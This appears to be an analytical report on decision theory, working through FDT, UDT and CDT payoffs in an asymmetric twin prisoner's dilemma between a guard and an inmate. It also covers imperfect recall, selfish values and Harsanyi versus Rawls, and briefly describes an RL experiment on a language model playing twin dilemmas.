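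Conditioning agents can also fail to cooperate. Two agents that began with slightly different principles and developed separately might have little in common by the time they met. An agent with little computing power might follow the conditioning theory so badly that it ignored the correlation. The post claims only that cooperation between conditioning agents breaks down less easily, because a small difference between them lowers p slightly instead of removing the connection.

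The result depends on giving each approximation its own variable. Yudkowsky and Soares use a looser standard for when two computations are the same. Their two calculators may differ in design, and when a predictor's model of an agent is imperfect, they call the dependence "weakened, but not eliminated". *Cheating Death in Damascus* likewise has an FDT agent cooperate with someone who runs a close approximation of her algorithm. The post objects that the paper never explains why a close approximation is enough. A commenter replies that people add such variables to a model to get useful predictions, and that different agents may reasonably draw them differently. On that view, the guard may use one variable for both twins if that predicts their behavior well. This makes FDT more usable, but its recommendations then depend partly on how the agent chooses to draw the graph.

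The post also raises the problem of asymmetric games, years before Thompson's example. It notes that most games are asymmetric, including most prisoner's dilemmas, since two players rarely value the outcomes identically. An agent that only compares actions in its own situation isn't setting the other player's output, so even agents who follow the ideal theory might face the difficulty about approximations. The post suggests that the agent might be able to simulate the other player's situation, or that it might be updateless about which side of the game it is on and adopt a policy of cooperating on either side. The post says asymmetry will probably make cooperation harder for approximate agents in both versions. Twins who have different roles and also reason imperfectly could therefore fail to match for two reasons, and a guard who conditions would have to allow for both in p.

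### Training a model in twin dilemmas

The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that trained the language model Kimi K2.6 on 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against another copy of itself. The training sampled 16 answers to a prompt at a time, scored each answer by its average points against the others, and reinforced it according to how far its score was above or below the group's average. This method compares choices while holding the other answers fixed, just as the guard holds q fixed on Thompson's graph. Suppose an answer gets 1 point for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone, and that 90% of the answers cooperate. In a large group, a cooperating answer then averages 0.8 points and a defecting one 1.8, so training favors defection,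 although universal defection would leave every answer with 0. After training, the model was also 3.4 times as likely to name CDT when asked for the correct decision theory. The experiment used a very simple setting, chosen to make the effect easy to observe. Both copies always received the same prompt, so the experiment did not test twins who learn different roles.

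## Whether payoffs are valued before or after the role is known

Thompson's guard and the guard who conditions on its own act disagree on what each option implies about the inmate's choice, but both count only the guard's payoffs. That is natural for a twin who knows it is the guard. An updateless agent, however, keeps using the probabilities it held before it learned its role, when it had an even chance of becoming the inmate. If the guard still gives the inmate's payoffs half the weight, it has a reason to cooperate even if its choice has no bearing on the inmate's.

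### The payoffs in Thompson's derivation

Thompson noticed that the FDT paper is unclear on this point. Equation (4) does not condition on the observation history x, but equation (1), the general formula for expected utility that Yudkowsky and Soares apply to all three theories, lets the probability of an outcome depend on x. In *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, Thompson writes that FDT's problems would be much worse if it updated on observations. He therefore assumes that FDT is "updateless in how it assesses outcomes" and tries to show that a problem remains.

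On that assumption, his conclusion that the guard defects needs a further premise, because defecting gains 4 − 2q points only if the sum counts the guard's payoffs alone. An agent who has not updated on its role gives probability 1/2 to being the guard and 1/2 to being the inmate. FDT(guard) determines the agent's own action if it is the guard and its twin's action if it is the inmate, so it affects the agent's payoff in both cases. The derivation includes only the case where the agent is the guard.

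Yudkowsky and Soares include such cases in their own examples. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an agent looking at a full box still counts the 1% of cases in which the box is empty. By the same standard, a guard should count the half of cases in which it is the inmate. A defender of Thompson could answer that the empty box is only a way things might have gone, whereas the inmate really exists, in another room, and the guard may regard it as somebody else.

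### Choosing per observation without updating on the role

The calculations below and the changes to Thompson's payoffs are this report's own. In the first case, the agent averages the guard's and the inmate's payoffs but still sets only one output at a time, holding the other fixed.

If FDT(inmate) is "cooperate", setting FDT(guard) to "cooperate" gives an average of 3.5 and setting it to "defect" gives 0.5. If FDT(inmate) is "defect", the averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Cooperating as the guard therefore gains 3 points in the first case and 1 in the second. If q is the probability that the inmate cooperates, the expected gain is

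3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q,

which is never less than 1.

The gain is positive because the guard's choice affects the inmate's payoff more than the guard's own. If the inmate cooperates, the guard loses 2 points by cooperating instead of defecting, and the inmate gains 8. If the inmate defects, the guard loses 4 and the inmate gains 6. An agent with an even chance of being either one therefore wants the guard to cooperate.

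The same calculation applies to the inmate's output, since swapping the roles leaves the averages unchanged. Both twins therefore cooperate without any change to Thompson's graph, which has no policy variable and no arrow between FDT(guard) and FDT(inmate).

The twins' similarity still matters here because an agent who might be the inmate has a payoff that may depend on FDT(guard). Its twin runs the same decision function and would act on that output. A self-interested CDT agent lacks this reason to cooperate and defects whether or not it knows its role.

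| | Values outcomes by its known role | Values outcomes by its earlier probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice per observation** | Both defect: guard 0, inmate −1 | Both cooperate: guard 4, inmate 3 |
| **Policy selection** | Both defect: guard 0, inmate −1 | Both cooperate: guard 4, inmate 3 |

With these payoffs, the result depends on how the agent values outcomes, not on whether it chooses acts or policies. Thompson suggested repairing FDT with a policy variable and an updateless expected value for each policy. The updateless expected value is enough to produce cooperation, but the policy variable alone is not, as the lower left of the table shows.

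### When each twin selects a policy for itself

A guard who knows its role and counts only its own payoff values the four policies at 6, 4, 0 and −4. Its best policy, worth 6, is "defect as guard, cooperate as inmate". The inmate's best policy is the reverse, "cooperate as guard, defect as inmate", which would give the inmate 5. Each twin then follows the part of its chosen policy that applies to its own role, so both defect, and the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1.

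When each twin counts only its own payoff, the two select different policies. There are then in effect two policy variables, and each twin was wrong to expect the policy it selected to govern the other's act as well. That expectation would be correct if both valued policies by the average payoff, since they would then select the same one.

A guard could avoid the error by applying the symmetry argument. If the inmate reasons the same way, its choice will mirror the guard's, so "I defect and my twin cooperates" is impossible. Only the two matching outcomes remain, and the guard prefers mutual cooperation. But this argument relies on a link between the twins' outputs, which Thompson's graph omits. Without that link, a guard who notices the error can only take the inmate's act as given, so it defects.

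*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* describes a similar failure in the game of chicken, where two drivers head toward each other. Each would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. A decision procedure called SADT evaluates a policy by assigning it to player 1 and treating player 2 as a new instance of SADT that adapts to it. If player 1 always goes straight, that instance would learn to swerve, so going straight looks best. But the real player 2 makes the same calculation, and they crash. The guard, by contrast, expects the inmate to carry out the guard's policy rather than adapt to it. In both games, though, each copy assumes an influence over the other that they can't both have.

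### Payoffs for which policy selection matters

Suppose a twin who cooperates alone gets four points less than before, so the inmate would get −9 and the guard −8. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The average is still 3.5 for mutual cooperation and −0.5 for mutual defection, but it falls to −1.5 when only one twin cooperates.

An updateless agent that selects a policy still chooses cooperation in both roles. If it chooses per observation, the result depends on what it expects of the other role. When the other output is "cooperate", cooperating gains 5 points. When the other output is "defect", cooperating loses 1 point. Mutual defection is therefore stable, because changing one role's act lowers the average from −0.5 to −1.5. The expected gain from cooperating is

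5q − (1 − q) = 6q − 1,

so the agent cooperates if q is above 1/6. That is a low bar, but choice per observation doesn't guarantee that the agent will clear it. An agent who expects defection in the other role defects in this one, and its expectation proves correct.

Economists have studied this problem in a different setting. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) discusses decision makers who lose information they once had. It also mentions an interpretation from a 1957 paper by Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organization whose members share the same interests but act at different points and may be unable to communicate. The twins must act without communicating, and they fit this description as long as both value outcomes by the average, because they then want the same thing.

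With perfect recall, a plan is best if the decision maker can't improve it by changing his action at any single point. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property and show that it fails under imperfect recall. In one of their examples, a person chooses left or right, forgets what he chose, and chooses again. Going right both times is best, but going left both times also passes the test because changing only one choice doesn't help. Mutual defection passes in the same way when a lone cooperator gets −8 or −9.

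The best policy passes the test, because any single change that raised the average would produce a better policy. An updateless agent that chooses per observation can therefore stay at the best policy if it expects the other role to follow it, but may not reach that policy if it expects something else.

A practical reason to use the weaker test anyway is that the best plan can be hard to find. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) reports that it is NP-complete to tell whether some plan reaches a target value or every plan falls short by a given margin, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Algorithms can more easily look for what the paper calls a CDT equilibrium, a plan that the agent can't improve by changing what it does in one information set (a group of situations it can't tell apart) while keeping to the plan everywhere else. According to *Imperfect-Recall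 Games* (2024), every game with imperfect recall has such an equilibrium. The twins can easily compare their four policies, but an agent with thousands of possible histories might have to settle for an equilibrium, which in a game like this one could be mutual defection.

### When the best policy favors the guard

If the guard got 13 rather than Thompson's 6 for defecting alone, the best policy would be for the guard to defect and the inmate to cooperate. That policy averages (13 − 5) ÷ 2 = 4, compared with 3.5 for mutual cooperation. It is best whenever the guard's payoff for defecting alone is above 12.

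Choosing separately for each observation gives the same answer. Cooperating as the inmate raises the average by 3 points if the guard cooperates and by 4.5 if the guard defects, so the inmate cooperates either way. A guard who expects this raises the average by half a point by defecting. With these payoffs, then, under either method the inmate accepts −5 so that the guard can get 13, which shows that updateless valuation doesn't always favor mutual cooperation.

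An inmate who knows its role may ask why it should comply. One answer is that the policy was the best one available when each twin had an even chance of either role. If the roles had been reversed, this twin would have got 13 because the other one complied. It can't expect that benefit as the guard if agents like it refuse as the inmate. If the inmate defects, the average payoff falls from 4 to −0.5. An updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging for a similar reason, since the agent Omega asks for money would have gained if the coin had landed the other way.

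The opposing answer is that the inmate is certain to get −1 by defecting and −5 by complying, because the guard defects either way. The guard gets the 13, and none of it goes to the inmate. The comparison with counterfactual mugging is also imperfect, because there the person who pays would herself have received the larger sum, whereas here a different twin actually receives the larger payoff.

The second answer is more persuasive here than in Thompson's own game. In that game, an inmate who cooperates with a cooperating guard gives up 2 points, but its 3 points are still better than the −1 it gets when both abandon the policy. Even an inmate who cares only about itself can therefore be glad that the twins follow the policy. When the guard's temptation is 13, the inmate would have done better if neither twin had ever considered policies, so its only reason to comply is that it might have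 been the guard.

The two answers differ over what the inmate wants. It has no motive to defect if it still wants the average to be high. But if it wants points only for itself, it has a motive to comply only insofar as it still reasons as though its role were undecided.

### Plans that are best only in advance

For a long time, game theorists mostly ignored problems in which forgetfulness makes a good plan stop looking good when the time comes to carry it out. Battigalli (1997) observes that most of game theory assumes perfect recall, which game theorists regard as part of being rational. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known counterexample to the theory's usual results is about an absentminded driver.

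The driver is in a bar, planning his trip home. To get home, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. At an exit, he can't tell which one it is or remember whether he has passed another. If he can't randomize, his best plan is to keep driving, which gives him 1. But when he reaches an exit with this plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving seems to be worth 2. If he acted on this reasoning, he would leave at the first exit and get 0.

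Randomizing doesn't remove the conflict. The driver's best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. When he reaches an exit, he assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he then reconsiders his probability of leaving, assuming that any new value will apply at both exits, he wants to change the plan. The only plan he wouldn't want to change is to leave with probability 5/9, but its expected payoff before he starts driving is about 1.19.

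The conflict disappears if the driver takes his behavior at the other exit as given. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is his average payoff from driving past the first exit and keeping to the plan at the second. The two options are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every best plan passes this kind of test, though they leave open whether this is the right way to reason.

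*Imperfect-Recall Games* describes later research, including a 2022 paper by Oesterheld and Conitzer, on which combinations of beliefs and decision theory keep such agents from accepting bets that together are sure to lose money. The dispute between CDT and EDT is narrower in this field. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) explains that it concerns how a player's choice affects her other choices within the same information set. The guard and the inmate know which role they have, so they are in different information sets. Under either theory in this form, a change in the guard's act would not come with a change in the inmate's. Both theories agree with Thompson's graph in that respect.

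The driver knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed, which is why Piccione and Rubinstein find his case paradoxical. The guard, by contrast, has learned the result of a random draw, but it changes its mind because it has stopped counting the inmate's payoff. If it still wanted the average to be high, it would gain 3 points or 1 by cooperating even when it knew its role. So the guard's case is closer to ordinary inconsistency, in which someone makes a plan and then comes to want something else.

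Economists often analyze problems of this kind by dividing a person into separate selves, none of whom can control the later ones. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute this approach to Strotz, and in their version all the selves have the same payoff. If the guard and the inmate each count only their own points, they are selves with conflicting interests, and the comparison with an organization of like-minded members no longer holds.

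Piccione and Rubinstein write that committing to the best advance plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, describe players who choose their strategies before the game starts and are then committed to them. Neither view settles whether a guard that never made a commitment should act as though it had.

### Whose payoff counts before the copying

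Before the copying there is one agent, and "my payoff" could later refer to the guard's points, the inmate's, or both. Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this kind of ambiguity among the theory's unsolved problems. Values are indexical when they refer to whoever holds them, such as a wish for my own comfort. Dai observes that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with them would want to change them. UDT avoids the difficulty by assuming that the agent has no such values, but people seem to have them.

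The assumption is built into Dai's formula. U(E) assigns one value to each complete history of the world, regardless of which agent is evaluating it. So the outcome in which the guard defects and the inmate cooperates can't be worth 6 to one twin and −5 to the other. U could average the two payoffs or give more weight to one role, but both twins must use the same U.

If U is the average and UDT 1.0 treats the other role's output as fixed, even UDT 1.0 has both twins cooperate under Thompson's payoffs. Menotim thought that the simpler version of UDT had the same problem as the simpler version of FDT. On this reading, it has that problem when a lone cooperator gets −8 or −9, but not in Thompson's game.

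*Where do selfish values come from?*, another of Dai's posts, distinguishes three ways to build a selfish agent, with different consequences for the twins. An agent could value only what it perceives. The guard and the inmate have separate perceptions after the copying, so each would count only its own payoff and defect on Thompson's graph. Alternatively, the agent's designer could give it fixed values that include a detailed description of the agent. Unless the description mentioned something that only one copy had, such as a location, both copies would fit it equally well and would presumably count both payoffs. Or the agent's values could change as it learned more. It might value the average until it learned its role and its own points afterward. Before learning its role, it would give up almost 4 points on average to keep its values from changing.

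A commenter on Dai's list of problems replies that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and irrational not to. The commenter compares copies who disagree about values to a person whose excessive preference for the near future puts her present self in conflict with her later selves. In this view, rational agents would settle the disagreement by negotiating with themselves. The twins can't negotiate after they learn their roles, so they would have to settle it before the copying, or each would have to work out what they would have agreed to and then keep to it.

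*another attempt to explain udt* summarizes Dai's idea as "You're all your copies at once" and applies the phrase to an agent that doesn't yet know which copy it is. Such an agent could count both payoffs without any special concern for others. After it learns its role, it can still count both, either because it cares about its twin or because it cares only about itself but declines to use what it has learned.

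These reasons produce the same averages but have different implications for CDT. If each twin cares equally about both, cooperating raises the average by 3 points or 1, whatever the other does. CDT then recommends cooperation too, as it did for the agents Schwarz proposed building, but the twins are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma. If each twin cares only about itself and ignores its role, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, and only a theory like FDT or UDT recommends cooperation.

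The same question about shared values arises in recent attempts to reconcile CDT with the best advance plan. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent in Newcomb's problem who thinks it may be a simulation that the predictor is running. If it is, then taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. With equal probabilities of being the simulation and the real agent, taking one box is worth

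0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than taking both, even by CDT's standard. But this works only if the simulation counts the real agent's money as its own. Cooper and colleagues give each decision problem a single utility function, so this condition holds by definition. A guard and an inmate who care only about their own points don't satisfy it.

The meaning of "before" can also matter. Cooper and colleagues note that if a predictor relied on an agent's DNA at birth, CDT applied at any time after the birth would recommend taking both boxes, even if that time was long before the choice. A similar problem shows up in the guard-inmate dilemma if, instead of roles being assigned at random, the original agent always becomes the guard and the new copy always becomes the inmate. If "my payoff" means the original's payoff, and both twins inherit the original's concern for it, the guard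 defects and the inmate willingly accepts −5. If it means the average of the two payoffs, they cooperate. If it means the payoff of whoever is choosing, they defect on Thompson's graph.

### Harsanyi and Rawls

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* suggests that agents in asymmetric games could ignore which side they are on, "à la Rawls and Harsanyi". The economist John Harsanyi argued that a person making an impartial moral judgment should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone affected, and should therefore maximize average utility. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing principles without knowing their own positions, behind a "veil of ignorance". But he denied that they should assume an equal chance of being in each position, and thought they would give priority to the worst-off position.

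In Thompson's game, Harsanyi's rule of maximizing the average payoff agrees with Rawls's rule of maximizing the worse-off twin's payoff. Mutual cooperation gives both the highest average, 3.5, and the best result for the worse-off twin, 3. The rules disagree when the guard's temptation payoff is 13. Harsanyi's rule then selects a policy that averages 4 but gives the inmate −5, while Rawls's rule selects mutual cooperation. Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for cases like this one, but the comparison still shows how much the inmate's sacrifice depends on maximizing expected value. A standard updateless agent maximizes expected value, so it chooses as Harsanyi's rule does.

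The twins are in one way a better case for Harsanyi than a society is, because the agent before the copying faced a random draw between two roles, whereas nobody ever has an equal chance of being any member of a society. Averaging also requires both payoffs to be on the same scale. The agent's own preferences can provide one, since it can compare being the guard in one outcome with being the inmate in another, but two strangers would have no such standard. The scale matters because multiplying all the guard's payoffs by five would change the best policy, even though a guard who knew its role would choose exactly as before. Mutual cooperation would then average (20 + 3) ÷ 2 = 11.5, while letting the guard defect alone would average (30 − 5) ÷ 2 = 12.5.

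In footnotes about agents with unequal computing power, the post questions how far this approach extends. The more powerful agent would have to believe that it could easily have been the weaker one. It might also have to use a worse approximation of its theory than it could manage, and it is unclear why it would want to. The post adds that this kind of updatelessness may partly be a matter of the agent's preferences.

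The guard faces the first of these doubts too if its role was never much in question. Let w be the probability that the agent gave to becoming the guard. Mutual cooperation is then worth

4w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + w,

while defecting as the guard and cooperating as the inmate is worth

6w − 5(1 − w) = 11w − 5.

The second policy is better when w is above 0.8. A similar calculation shows that the reverse policy is best when w is below 0.2. An agent that valued only its own future payoff would therefore favor mutual cooperation in advance only if it thought it had at least a one-in-five chance of ending up in each role.
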